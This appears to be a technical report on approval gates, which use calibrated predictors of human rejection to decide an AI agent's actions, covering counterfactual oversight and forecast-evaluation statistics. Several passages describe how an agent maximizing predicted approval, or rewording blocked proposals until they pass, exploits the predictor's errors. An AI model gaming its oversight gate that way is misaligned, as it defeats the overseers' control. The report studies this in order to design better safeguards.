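# When a calibrated predictor of human approval is precise enough to gate an AI's actions

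## Letting a prediction of human approval decide what an AI may do

An approval gate is a safety check on an AI system that acts on its own, for example by running commands on a computer, moving money or sending messages. Before the system acts, a separate learned model estimates how likely a responsible human would be to reject the action. If the estimate is low enough, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the gate stops it or passes it to a person. The gate is meant to keep some of the protection of human oversight at a speed and volume that no human could match. In *Automating Supervision of AI Delegates*, Tallinn and Ngo describe delegation and supervision as two ways for people to deal with highly capable AI systems. An approval gate automates most of the supervision, and developers of coding agents already use such gates for some approvals.

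The *overseer* is the person or group whose judgment is meant to count. The *approval predictor* is the learned model that estimates the probability that the overseer would reject an action. The *gate* is the rule that uses this probability to decide whether to allow the action. Its main setting is the *tolerance*, the highest predicted probability of rejection at which it allows an action.

Suppose an agent is freeing up disk space behind a gate with a tolerance of 1%. It proposes deleting a folder of temporary files. The predictor puts the chance of rejection at 0.2%, so the gate allows the deletion. The agent then proposes deleting a folder named "backups". The predictor gives 40%, so the gate refers the decision to a person. When the agent proposes reformatting the whole disk, the predictor gives 97%, and the gate blocks the action without asking anyone. Separating the actions to ask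 about from those to block requires a second cut-off above the tolerance, which mostly affects how much of people's time the gate uses. Safety depends on the tolerance, because nobody reviews an action whose predicted chance of rejection falls below it.

### The error rates

A *bad action* here means one that the overseer would reject on careful review, whether or not it is harmful. An overseer can approve an action that turns out to do damage or reject a harmless one, and a gate that perfectly reproduced the overseer's decisions would repeat those mistakes.

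A gate's *miss rate* is the share of bad actions that it allows, and its *false-block rate* is the share of acceptable actions that it stops or sends to a person. For a fixed predictor, a higher tolerance lets through more actions of both kinds, which can only raise the miss rate and lower the false-block rate. The pair of rates at a given tolerance is the gate's *operating point*.

How many bad actions get out also depends on the *base rate*, the share of all proposed actions that are bad. The base rate belongs to the agent and its work, and no change to the predictor's threshold alters it directly. Write *b* for the base rate, *m* for the miss rate and *f* for the false-block rate. Then the share of bad actions among those the gate allows is

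*bm* / (*bm* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*)).

As an illustration with invented but plausible numbers, suppose an agent proposes 100,000 actions, of which 100 are bad. The gate misses 20% of the bad actions and wrongly holds up 2% of the acceptable ones. It then allows 97,922 actions, of which 20, or about one in 4,900, are bad. It also holds up 1,998 acceptable actions to catch 80 bad ones. Someone who looked only at the allowed actions would see very few bad ones, even though the gate let through a fifth of the actions the overseer would have refused. That may be acceptable if each of the 20 takes an hour to repair, but not if one of them deletes the only copy of a customer database.

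### The human in the counterfactual loop

*Human in counterfactual loop*, by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, is a clear early statement of the idea of replacing real approval with predicted approval. Christiano starts from three familiar arrangements. A fully autonomous system runs without supervision. With a human *in* the loop, the system does what a person tells it to do, and with a human *on* the loop, a person watches and may override it. He adds a fourth, in which the system does what it predicts a human would have told it to do if consulted.

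Whenever the system needs human feedback, it first flips a coin that comes up heads with a very small probability, such as 0.001%. On heads, it sends the decision and the relevant context to a real person; otherwise it consults nobody. In both cases, it predicts what feedback the person would give if the coin came up heads, and acts as though it had received that feedback. The person's real answer can arrive much later, because it serves mainly as a new training example for the predictor. The small chance of a real consultation also gives the prediction a well-defined target.

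Using a predictor saves human time. One person can supervise many machines, and the machines don't have to wait for approval. The person can also spend minutes or hours reviewing a decision that a machine made in seconds, so the predictor can be built to predict a more considered judgment than live supervision would yield. This is why the definition of a bad action above refers to careful review.

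Web copies of the text are undated, but other evidence places the idea in 2015. A reply by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015), dated 31 December, already discusses the mechanism in detail. The text belongs to *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, whose index page was last edited on 2 February 2016 and acknowledges a grant from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit whose first grant program was the *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*. The institute's page for the grant, *Counterfactual Human Oversight* (2023), went online much later. It lists $50,000 for Christiano, then at the University of California, Berkeley, and its project summary already includes the safety requirement that the AI system not cause harm by mispredicting the human operator.

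Christiano's follow-up, *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, explains why designers would flip a coin to choose which decisions to label instead of collecting a good set of labelled examples beforehand. Examples gathered in advance may differ from what the system meets in use, and a predictor may have learned patterns that hold only in those examples. If the designers flip the coin after the system has made its decision, and the system cannot foresee the result, any decision might become a training example. There can then be no noticeable difference between labelled and unlabelled cases, so a predictor that does well on the labelled cases must also do well on the rest.

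An ordinary gate, which asks a person only when the predictor is unsure, does not have this strong property. It collects labels only for doubtful actions, so the predictor can repeat a confident mistake indefinitely without anyone correcting it. A gate needs to ask when the predictor is unsure, to protect the action at hand, but it also needs the random draw to check the predictor.

The word "noticeable" is the weakest part of the argument. At Christiano's illustrative rate, the draw picks one decision in 100,000. If one action in a thousand is bad, the draw picks a bad one on average once in 100 million decisions. A predictor could therefore be right about every drawn case for a very long time and still be useless against the actions the gate is meant to catch. Christiano's partial answer is that a capable predictor learns from much more than direct verdicts. Someone who hears "please be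 careful with those boxes" can tell that the speaker would object to a plan that involves dropping them, even without past examples of dropped boxes. Many similar systems can also pool their labels. For weaker predictors, he concedes that regular consultation may be the only way to get good predictions.

### Where the failures go

Christiano argues that, with a strong predictor, every failure of the system is either a failure of the predictor or a failure that would also have happened under real human oversight. If the predicted answer matches the one the overseer would have given, the system does exactly what it would have done with the overseer present, so it can only behave differently when the prediction is wrong.

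The logic of this argument is hard to fault. An engineer can use it to decide where to look for failures, but not to estimate how many there will be. Christiano was optimistic on that point too. He expected good enough predictors to exist by the time AI reached broadly human level, because the predictor never needs superhuman ability.

The exchange at the end of 2015 was about what "good enough" means. Christiano defended a weak claim and a strong one, and Yudkowsky quotes and answers both. The weak claim is that replacing the human with a prediction causes no new catastrophe unless the prediction is inaccurate. The strong claim is that, if the human is sensible, it causes none unless the prediction is *obviously and badly* wrong. The strong claim matters much more for a gate because, if it holds, even a rather crude predictor can prevent the worst outcomes, since crude predictors still get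 the obvious cases right.

Yudkowsky mostly accepted the weak claim, provided that the human would give the same answer without having lived through the previous 99 decisions, which the system only simulated. He gave two examples against the strong claim. In the first, a human can see into ten barrels and the AI cannot. Nine barrels hold red balls, and each time the human says "red". The tenth holds white balls, but the AI predicts "red" again. The human sees this as a glaring error, even though it was the sensible guess for anyone who knew only the earlier answers. A prediction that is reasonable given the data can thus be obviously wrong to the overseer in new cases, which are where the overseer's judgment matters most. Yudkowsky concluded that predictions have to be "really actually accurate" to be good enough.

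In the second example, small errors add up. Suppose a human would raise an important objection in about one round out of a hundred, and disaster follows if nobody ever raises it. In any single round, the best guess is that the human stays silent, so a system that acts on the best guess will go through all hundred rounds without encountering the objection. If the rounds were independent, a real human would have objected at least once in about 63% of such runs. Using probabilities instead of best guesses may not prevent this. A predictor that gives a 1% chance of objection in every round is exactly right each time, but a gate that tolerates a 2% chance still allows all hundred steps.

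Christiano makes a more modest claim about weak predictors, which is that a system with a poor model of humans may make mistakes a person would have caught, but will not fail because its preferences differ from the person's. Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, lists an open problem that puts this claim in doubt. A system that cannot predict a human exactly has to approximate, and the approximation might behave like a human-like agent with non-human values. Christiano's argument does not settle whether a predictor's errors are scattered or lean consistently one way, so this has to be measured.

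### A constraint or a goal

A system can use the same predictor as a *constraint* or as a *goal*. When the prediction is a constraint, the agent chooses its action for other reasons, such as getting the task done, and the gate lets it act only if the predicted probability of rejection is at or below the tolerance. When the prediction is a goal, the agent looks for the action with the highest predicted approval. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) sets out a research programme of the second kind, in which an agent is trained on reward from a model learned from user feedback. Christiano's loop could use the prediction either way, but in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* he describes the learner as trying to do what the evaluator would rate highly, which makes the prediction a goal.

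A rare error in the predictor can do much more harm when an agent maximizes predicted approval than when it ignores the predictor. Suppose an agent has 10,000 possible actions, and one of them is disastrous but the predictor gives it the lowest probability of rejection. An agent that chooses at random takes that action once in 10,000 choices on average, while an agent that maximizes predicted approval takes it every time. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* gives exploiting a bug in the environment simulator as an example of a degenerate solution that agents should avoid. An agent that maximizes predicted approval would exploit an error in the predictor in the same way.

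Using predicted approval as a constraint rather than a goal requires less of the predictor. It only has to judge correctly whether each proposed action should be allowed, without ranking excellent actions above good ones. This advantage shrinks if the agent learns which proposals the gate allows. An agent that rewords a blocked proposal until it passes is searching for the predictor's errors, even if nobody gave it predicted approval as a goal.

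Using a gate as a constraint also assumes that stopping is safe. Stopping is usually safe when the action is deleting a file, but Christiano's examples of autonomous systems include ones that trade assets or operate heavy machinery, where stopping halfway can be more dangerous than continuing.

### Two meanings of "precise"

In machine learning, "precision" is the share of the items a classifier flags that truly belong to the class it is looking for. This report calls that statistic "classifier precision". The gate in the numerical example flagged 2,078 actions, of which 80 were bad, so its classifier precision was just under 4%. The figure is low mainly because bad actions are rare. The gate still caught four-fifths of the bad actions and held up only one acceptable action in fifty. High classifier precision can also be misleading. A gate that stopped only five of the 100 bad actions, and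 nothing else, would have a classifier precision of 100% and a miss rate of 95%. Classifier precision measures how much of the reviewers' time goes to false alarms.

"Precise" without that label means that the predictor gives different probabilities to actions whose real chances of rejection differ. A predictor can be right on average without doing this. Suppose it gives each of the same 100,000 actions, 100 of them bad, a 0.1% chance of rejection. Its forecast is exactly correct for the set as a whole. With the tolerance at 1%, the gate allows everything, including all 100 bad actions, even though the share of bad actions among those allowed, 0.1%, is within the tolerance. With the tolerance at 0.05%, the gate stops everything and the agent does no work. No setting can separate the bad actions from the rest, because the predictor gives the deletion of a backup the same probability as the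 deletion of a temporary file. Real predictors are less coarse than this one, but the question remains how much finer they must be for a gate to catch the rare bad action and still let the ordinary ones through.

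## Calibration, sharpness and resolution

People who grade rain forecasts check whether rain falls on 30% of the days with a 30% forecast and, separately, whether the forecasts distinguish wet days from dry ones. An approval predictor also gives probabilities for a yes-or-no event, rejection, so the same measures apply to it. For each proposed action, let *y* be 1 if the overseer would reject it on careful review and 0 otherwise, and let *p* be the predictor's probability of rejection. Let *b* again be the base rate.

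*Calibration* means that, for every value *p* the predictor gives,

P(*y* = 1 | *p*) = *p*.

If a predictor is calibrated, 2% of the actions with a 2% forecast are bad. Tsyplakov (2011), in *Evaluating Density Forecasts*, calls this *auto-calibration* because it conditions only on the information in the forecast itself. If a gate allows only actions with forecasts at or below a tolerance, the share of allowed actions that are bad equals their average forecast, so it cannot exceed the tolerance. Calibration sets no such limit on the miss rate.

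*Sharpness* is how close the forecasts lie to 0 and 1. It is a property of the forecasts alone, whereas calibration depends on how the forecasts compare with the outcomes (Bosse, Gruson and colleagues, 2022, *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R*). A convenient measure is the average of *p*(1 − *p*), which is smaller for sharper forecasts. It is 0 when every forecast is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum, 0.25, when every forecast is one half.

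*Resolution* measures how much actual rejection rates differ between groups of actions with different forecasts. If *r*(*p*) is the share of bad actions among those with forecast *p*, resolution is the average of (*r*(*p*) − *b*)² over all actions. Resolution uses forecasts only to group actions, so changing every 2% forecast to 70% would ruin the calibration but leave the resolution unchanged, provided no other action already had a 70% forecast.

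Sharpness is worthless without calibration and resolution. Suppose a predictor picks 100 of 10,000 actions at random, gives each a 100% chance of rejection, and gives the rest 0%. No predictor can be sharper, and if humans would reject 100 of the 10,000 actions, its average forecast even matches the base rate. But the actions it picked are no more likely to be rejected than the others, so its resolution is zero, and its calibration is very poor.

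### Murphy's decomposition of the Brier score

The *Brier score* is the average of (*p* − *y*)² over all actions. A perfect predictor scores 0, and higher scores are worse. In *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973), Murphy split the score into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, writes the parts out for a forecaster who uses a limited number of distinct values. Of *N* actions, let *nₖ* have the forecast *pₖ*, and let *rₖ* be the share of those that are bad. Then

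reliability = Σ (*nₖ*/*N*)(*rₖ* − *pₖ*)²

resolution = Σ (*nₖ*/*N*)(*rₖ* − *b*)²

uncertainty = *b*(1 − *b*).

Reliability is the penalty for miscalibration, so despite its name lower is better, and a calibrated predictor has a reliability of zero. Resolution is subtracted because sorting actions into groups with different rejection rates improves the score. Uncertainty depends only on the base rate, so no predictor can change it.

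The formula follows from two steps of variance arithmetic. Among actions with forecast *pₖ*, the average squared error is (*rₖ* − *pₖ*)² + *rₖ*(1 − *rₖ*), the squared bias plus the variance of the outcomes. The squared bias, averaged over the groups, is the reliability. The total variance of the outcomes, *b*(1 − *b*), is the uncertainty, and it equals the variance within groups plus the variance between them. The variance between groups is the resolution, so the variance within groups is uncertainty minus resolution.

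Siegert's own derivation compares forecasts. The recalibrated forecast replaces each original forecast with the actual rejection rate of its group. Reliability is how much this recalibration lowers the Brier score. Uncertainty is the Brier score of a constant forecast of the base rate, and resolution is how much lower the recalibrated forecast's score is than that.

This decomposition separates what a developer can fix after training from what requires a better predictor. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert point out that a statistical correction can in principle always fix reliability but cannot improve resolution. Improving resolution requires more information or better use of it. Bröcker showed in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) that a better-informed forecast has more resolution. He also showed that the decomposition holds for every proper scoring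 rule, meaning any score whose expected value is best when the forecaster reports the true probability.

Recalibration also improves forecasts less on new data than on past data. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* shows that a decomposition computed from a finite archive overestimates how much recalibration could improve the score. In a group with only one or two bad actions, the observed rate is mostly due to chance, so recalibrating to it carries that chance error into future forecasts.

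### Three calibrated predictors

In this example, 100 of 10,000 proposed actions are bad, so the base rate is 1% and the uncertainty term is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. Each of the three predictors below is perfectly calibrated on these actions, so its reliability term is zero and its Brier score is uncertainty minus resolution.

| Predictor | Forecasts | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAT | 1% for all 10,000 actions (100 bad) | 0 | 0.0099 |
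| CLEARING | 0.1% for 9,000 actions (9 bad); 9.1% for 1,000 (91 bad) | 0.0007 | 0.0092 |
| FLAGGING | about 0.6% for 9,950 actions (60 bad); 80% for 50 (40 bad) | 0.0031 | 0.0068 |

For CLEARING, the resolution is 0.9 × (0.001 − 0.01)² + 0.1 × (0.091 − 0.01)², or about 0.00073. For FLAGGING, it is 0.995 × (0.006 − 0.01)² + 0.005 × (0.8 − 0.01)², or about 0.0031. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (Pohle, 2020) suggests dividing resolution by uncertainty, which gives the share of the variation that the forecasts explain, much like R² in regression. That share is 0 for FLAT, 7% for CLEARING and 32% for FLAGGING.

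FLAGGING's lead comes almost entirely from 50 actions, which supply more than 99% of its resolution because resolution squares the distance from the base rate, and 80% is far from 1%. CLEARING moves 9,000 actions from 1% down to 0.1%. This is a tenfold reduction in risk but a distance of only 0.9 percentage points, so it adds less than 0.0001 to CLEARING's resolution. The distinction between low and very low risk therefore has little effect on the Brier score, although a strict gate relies on it. FLAGGING's better Brier score does not make it the better gate, because which gate is better depends on the tolerance.

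Siegert notes that the base rate can also be too easy a benchmark. He analysed forecasts of European summer temperatures, issued in April and May, using an error score in kelvins. The forecasts had a resolution of 0.079 K relative to the long-run distribution of temperatures, but 0.043 K relative to a simple forecast based on the previous summer. An approval predictor should likewise be compared with a crude rule, such as one that treats deleting files as riskier than reading them. Such a rule already has some resolution, so the predictor is useful only for what it adds to the rule.

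### Why sharpness and resolution coincide under calibration

If a predictor is calibrated, the actual rate *r*(*p*) in each group equals the forecast *p*. Resolution is then the average of (*p* − *b*)². Calibration also makes the average forecast equal to *b*, so this is simply the variance of the forecasts. The average of *p*(1 − *p*), the measure of sharpness, comes to

*b*(1 − *b*) − variance of *p* = uncertainty − resolution = Brier score.

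Calibrated predictors facing the same actions therefore rank in the same order by sharpness, resolution or Brier score. Someone who was sure of the calibration could also compute the Brier score without any outcomes, by averaging *p*(1 − *p*) over the predictions. For CLEARING, this average is 0.9 × 0.001 × 0.999 + 0.1 × 0.091 × 0.909, which again gives 0.0092.

All of this depends on calibration. If CLEARING's two forecasts are swapped, so that the 9,000 safer actions get 9.1% and the 1,000 riskier ones get 0.1%, the resolution is still 0.0007 because the sorting has not changed. But the reliability term rises from zero to 0.0081 and the Brier score rises to 0.0173, much worse than FLAT's. Recalibration would repair this predictor completely. The earlier random predictor, which gives 100% to 100 actions picked by chance, scores 0.0198 on average, twice FLAT's score, and recalibration could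 only turn it into FLAT.

### The sharpness principle

In 2007 the statisticians Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery proposed that a forecaster should maximize sharpness subject to calibration. Their proposal concerned forecasts that give a whole probability distribution for a quantity such as tomorrow's temperature. It rested on a conjecture, the *sharpness principle*, that a forecaster who does this is in effect aiming for the ideal forecast, the true distribution of the outcome. A weaker version held only that a sufficiently calibrated forecaster is never sharper than the ideal one. According to Pohle, they stated the conjecture "deliberately loosely" because nobody yet knew which notion of calibration it needed.

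Whether the principle holds depends on the notion of calibration. Pal (2009), in *On a Conjectured Sharpness Principle for Probabilistic Forecasting with Calibration*, offered a proof of the weaker version for *probabilistic calibration*, which requires that 10% of outcomes fall below the forecasts' 10% mark, and likewise for every other percentage. The proof was wrong, and Machete (2012), in *Early Warning with Calibrated and Sharper Probabilistic Forecasts*, reproduces a counterexample that Pal himself published in 2010. Its forecasts run too low in one period and too high in the next. These errors cancel in the calibration check, so the forecasts pass even though they are on average narrower than the true distribution.

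In a simpler example from Machete, the outcome is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Each round, the forecaster divides that range into equal slices, picks one at random and predicts that the outcome will fall inside it. Over many rounds, the average forecast matches the distribution of outcomes, a property called *marginal calibration*, even though every forecast is overconfident. The random predictor above does the same with yes-or-no events.

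Tsyplakov proved the principle for auto-calibration. If a forecast is auto-calibrated, outcomes follow it whenever the forecaster issues it. Its expected score under a proper scoring rule is therefore the score it would get if it were true, which depends only on the forecast and measures its sharpness. The ideal forecast has the best expected score of all forecasts that use the same information, so it is also the sharpest of those that are auto-calibrated. For yes-or-no events, auto-calibration is the ordinary definition of calibration, so the principle applies to approval predictors.

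The principle is of limited help in practice, because perfect auto-calibration may be out of reach, as Tsyplakov concedes, and the principle cannot rank predictors that fall short of it. Pohle gives the example of forecasting the sum of a knowable part and an unknowable part, each with a variance of 1. A forecaster who ignores the evidence and always forecasts the average is calibrated and has a mean squared error of 2. A forecaster who observes the knowable part with noise of variance *v*, and takes the observation at face value, is miscalibrated and has an error of 1 + *v*, which is lower than 2 when *v* is below 1. Shrinking the noisy observation towards the average by the right amount restores calibration and reduces the error to 1 + *v*/(1 + *v*), which is lower than both.

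Pohle instead proposes reducing miscalibration and increasing resolution jointly, which, by Murphy's decomposition, is the same as improving the score. Measuring both also helps with diagnosis, because an audit that tests only calibration can miss a decline in accuracy. In the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, Pohle found no sign of miscalibration in the average forecasts of inflation and economic growth. Yet forecasts for the next quarter were much less accurate than forecasts for the current one, because they had less resolution.

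### Calibration within groups

A calibrated predictor is right on average over all the actions that share a forecast, but those actions may have little else in common. Suppose CLEARING gives 9,000 actions a 0.1% chance of rejection, and humans would reject 9 of them, which matches the forecast. If 400 of the actions change a production database, and 8 of the 9 rejections are among those 400, the rejection rate for database changes is 2%, twenty times the forecast. CLEARING is still perfectly calibrated, and a gate with a tolerance of 0.1% would meet it overall despite exceeding it for database changes.

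CLEARING and FLAGGING also fail this sort of test against each other. FLAGGING gives 80% to 50 actions, 40 of which are bad. CLEARING gives each of those 50 at most 9.1%, so its forecasts for them add up to fewer than five bad actions. CLEARING gives 0.1% to 9,000 actions, 9 of which are bad, but FLAGGING's forecasts for those add up to at least 54. Each predictor's forecasts match the number of bad actions exactly when actions are grouped by its own forecasts, but are far off when they are grouped by the other's. Strähl and Ziegel (2015), in *Cross-calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, study the stricter requirement that a forecast stay calibrated given what other forecasters predicted.

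*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced a general version called *multicalibration*, motivated by fairness. A lender can give every member of a disadvantaged community the community's average chance of repaying a loan. These forecasts are calibrated, but members who would certainly have repaid still get no loan. This is FLAT applied within one group. To rule it out, multicalibration requires calibration to within an error *α* in every group in a chosen collection, and the groups may overlap. For an approval predictor, the groups might be deletions, deletions outside the agent's working folder, and actions that touch customer data.

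The collection cannot include every possible group. One such group consists of exactly the bad actions, and calibration within it would require a forecast of 100% for each, which is perfect prediction. The miss rate is an error rate within that group, which is one way to see why calibration doesn't control it. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore limit the collection to groups that a computation of bounded complexity can pick out from the available data, and that each make up at least a share *γ* of the population. Within those limits, they show how to turn any predictor into a multicalibrated one with no greater squared error. *Low-Degree Multicalibration* (2022) notes that multicalibration becomes infeasible in practice when there are more than a few possible outcomes, but a gate needs only two, approval and rejection.

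*α* is a problem for a gate because it is an absolute error. With *α* at one percentage point, a forecast of 0.1% is compatible with an actual rate of 1.1%. A useful guarantee needs an *α* well below the tolerance, which takes a lot of data. The simplest bound that Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give on the number of labelled examples grows with 1/(*α*⁶*γ*⁶), so cutting *α* by a factor of ten multiplies the bound by a million. They go on to improve that bound, and real data may require fewer examples than the worst case.

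Checking also takes many observations. Strähl and Ziegel simulated two forecasters who each placed their probabilities in one of five bands, which makes 25 combinations to test. With 10,000 observations, a forecaster who always had the correct band passed the test in only 11% of runs, because a single combination with few observations was enough to fail it. The pass rate was 85% with a million observations and 99% with five million. The event in this simulation happened nearly half the time, and the bands were 20 percentage points wide. Checking is harder when rejections are rare and the tolerance is 0.1%. A developer can realistically check only a handful of groups that matter, such as irreversible actions, and has to choose them in advance.

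### Calibration at very low probabilities

A gate with a low tolerance uses only the bottom of the probability scale, where errors are easy to overlook. Statisticians face a similar problem when they forecast extreme events, such as rainfall above a very high threshold. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2024) defines a forecast as *tail calibrated* only if the actual frequency of exceeding the threshold, divided by the forecast probability, approaches 1 as the threshold rises. The definition uses a ratio because both probabilities shrink towards zero, so the difference between them also shrinks, even if the forecast is ten times too low.

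Calibration on average does not imply tail calibration. Allen and colleagues describe a forecaster who draws the scale of each forecast at random, independently of the true scale. Taken together, the forecasts are right about how often the outcome exceeds any threshold, but when a large outcome occurs, the forecast has usually underestimated its size. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) separates these two aspects as occurrence and severity. Rejection is a yes-or-no event and has no severity, so only the occurrence ratio applies to gates, by analogy. Among actions with forecasts below the tolerance, it is the number of bad actions divided by the sum of the forecasts. For an exactly calibrated predictor this ratio is 1. Real predictors are only approximately calibrated, and one that is accurate to within one percentage point can still have a ratio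 of 10 when the forecast is 0.1%.

The rarity of bad actions makes such errors more likely. *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (2025) finds that the rarer one class is in the training data, the worse the miscalibration, on each of three measures. Developers often respond by balancing the data, which can itself cause miscalibration. If a developer keeps all 100 bad actions and a random 100 of the 9,900 acceptable ones, the odds of rejection in the training data are 99 times too high, and an action with a true risk of 1% gets a forecast of about 50%. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) found that discarding common cases at random is dangerous for calibration, especially when the imbalance is large, while generating synthetic rare cases worsens it only slightly. One round of recalibration afterwards repaired both, with almost no loss in how well the models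 ranked cases. That is encouraging, but the most unbalanced data in the study had about 70 common cases for each rare one, and the main results rest on a measure that barely detects errors in the lowest forecasts.

### What expected calibration error hides

That measure is the *expected calibration error*, or ECE, the usual summary of calibration in machine learning. To compute it, one sorts the forecasts into bins, often ten bins of equal width, and takes

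ECE = Σ (*nₖ*/*N*) |*rₖ* − *pₖ*|,

where *k* now runs over the bins and *pₖ* is the average forecast in a bin. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) describes it as the area between the predictor's calibration curve and the line of perfect calibration. The review also notes that a constant forecast of the base rate gets a perfect ECE, which is the case of FLAT.

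ECE can miss miscalibration within a bin. Suppose we assign CLEARING's forecasts to the 10,000 actions at random. As before, 9,000 actions get 0.1% and 1,000 get 9.1%, but now about 1% of the actions in each group are bad. A gate with a tolerance of 0.1% would let through about 90 bad actions, ten times the 9 that the forecasts imply. With ten bins of equal width, both forecasts fall into the bin from 0 to 10%. The average forecast and the actual rate in that bin are both 1%, so the ECE is exactly zero.

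Giving each forecast value its own bin raises the ECE of the shuffled predictor only to 1.6 percentage points. Half of that comes from the 1,000 actions with forecasts that are too high, which lead to some unnecessary questions but don't make the gate less safe. The dangerous error, forecasts that are ten times too low on 90% of all actions, adds the other 0.8 points. A forecast of *p* that is ten times too low can add at most 9*p* to the ECE. At a forecast of 0.01%, that is at most 0.09 points, too little to notice. The reliability term of the Brier score is even less sensitive because it squares the difference between the forecast and the observed frequency. The tenfold error on the 9,000 actions adds about 0.00007 to a score of roughly 0.01.

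The binning problem also affects Murphy's decomposition. *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, by Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe, showed that when forecasts vary within a bin, the three terms no longer add up to the Brier score, and two more terms are needed to account for that variation. In its example of sea temperature forecasts, the three-term sum was up to 25% too high with few bins. With ten equal bins, the original, unshuffled CLEARING has zero resolution. Its three terms add up to 0.0099, and its decomposition is the same as FLAT's.

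An alternative is the *maximum calibration error*, which reports the error in the worst bin instead of the average. *Socrates Loss* (2026) defines it but declines to use it, because bins with few cases can make it unstable. Another drawback for gates is that it, too, measures differences in percentage points. For the shuffled predictor with separate bins, the worst bin is at 9.1%, where the forecast is 8.1 points too high. The more dangerous error is in the bin at 0.1%, but it is only 0.9 points.

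Even infinitely fine bins would not expose errors that cancel among actions with the same forecast. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026) shows how overconfidence in one region of the inputs and underconfidence in another can produce a reliability diagram that looks well calibrated. This happens with the database changes above, whose 2% rate averages with the near-zero rate of the other actions to the 0.1% that CLEARING assigns to them all.

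For a gate, a direct count is more informative than any of these summaries. The overseer carefully reviews a random sample of the actions whose forecasts fall below the tolerance, and the number of bad actions is divided by the sum of all the forecasts in the sample. The same calculation is then repeated for each group of actions where a mistake would be serious. If CLEARING's 9,000 low forecasts are correct, a random sample of 9,000 similar actions should contain about 9 bad ones, give or take 3. A count of 90 would clearly show a problem, and even 20 would be strong evidence of one. A count of 12 could mean either that the forecasts are a quarter too low or that the sample was unlucky. The result also applies only to actions like those in the sample, and an agent in use may stop proposing such actions.

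## Proper scores and the value of a forecast to a decision

A gate with a tolerance between 0.1% and 0.6% lets most of an agent's work through if it uses CLEARING and none if it uses FLAGGING, although FLAGGING has the better Brier score. The Brier score is a sound measure of a forecaster, but it averages over many possible decisions, and a gate always faces the same one.

### Scoring rules that reward honest forecasts

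Under a proper scoring rule, reporting the true probability minimizes the expected penalty. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, call such a rule *strictly proper* if every other report has a higher expected penalty. The proof that the Brier score is strictly proper takes two lines. If the overseer would reject an action with probability *q*, a forecast of *p* has the expected penalty

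*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²

= (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The forecast affects only the squared term, which is zero when *p* = *q* and positive otherwise.

Some natural-looking rules fail this test, such as the absolute error |*p* − *y*|. Its expected value is *q* + *p*(1 − 2*q*), which rises with *p* whenever *q* is below one half, so the best report for any such event is zero. Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist’s Guide to Epistemic Utility*, gives the example of drawing a ball from an urn that holds one red, one green and one blue ball. Someone who gives each colour a probability of zero has a total absolute error of 1, while someone who correctly gives each colour one third has an error of 4/3. An approval predictor trained on absolute error would learn to report a risk of 0% for every action whose true risk is below 50%.

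The main alternative to the Brier score is the *logarithmic score*, which is −ln *p* if the overseer rejects the action and −ln(1 − *p*) if not. It is also strictly proper, but it penalizes errors about rare events much more heavily. Suppose the true risk of an action is 1% and the predictor gives 0.1%. The error raises the expected Brier score by 0.00008, less than 1% of the 0.0099 expected from a correct forecast. It raises the expected logarithmic score by 0.014, a quarter of the 0.056 expected from a correct forecast.

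This difference changes which predictor scores best. On the 10,000 actions of the running example, the logarithmic scores are 0.0560 for FLAT, 0.0376 for CLEARING and 0.0391 for FLAGGING. CLEARING is now slightly better than FLAGGING because the logarithmic score gives it much more credit for lowering its forecast for 9,000 actions from 1% to 0.1%.

Real forecasters also change rank when the scoring rule changes. In *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, Merkle and Steyvers compared ten people who had all forecast the same 21 world events. The person who ranked third by the Brier score ranked last by the logarithmic score, after making extreme forecasts that turned out wrong. The rank correlation between the two lists was only 0.15, though Merkle and Steyvers allow that a group larger than ten might show less movement. Propriety ensures only that the true probabilities get the best expected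 score. In practice all forecasts fall short of the true probabilities, and *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (Pic, Dombry and colleagues, 2024) points out that propriety offers no general guarantee about such forecasts.

Under the logarithmic score, a predictor that gives 0% to a single action that turns out to be bad gets an infinitely bad average, however well it did on the other 9,999. Dimitriadis and colleagues analyse a comparison of solar flare forecasts in which the Korean Space Weather Agency got such a score, although it beat one of its three competitors by the Brier score. They also quote the economist Reinhard Selten, who objected that the logarithmic score implies that "small differences between small probabilities should be taken very seriously".

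For a gate, some of those differences *are* serious, since it can allow an action at 0.1% and stop it at 1%. Selten's objection is stronger for much smaller probabilities. Levinstein makes this point about the risk of a house fire. Risks of 1% and 0.01% call for very different spending on insurance, but nobody would act differently on one in a million and one in ten million.

### A score is an average over thresholds

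The disagreement between the two scores can be explained exactly in terms of *threshold loss*. A gate with threshold *t* stops every action whose forecast is above *t*. Its threshold loss, written *ℓₜ*(*p*, *y*), is *t* for each acceptable action it stops, 1 − *t* for each bad action it allows, and zero for each correct decision. At a threshold of 0.5%, the loss from allowing a bad action is therefore 199 times the loss from stopping an acceptable one. Threshold loss is proper but not strictly proper, because it treats forecasts of 0.1% and 0.4% alike if both are below the threshold.

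Schervish proved in *A general method for comparing probability assessors* (1989) that, leaving aside some technical exceptions, every proper score for a yes-or-no event is a weighted average of threshold losses:

score(*p*, *y*) = ∫₀¹ *w*(*t*) *ℓₜ*(*p*, *y*) d*t*,

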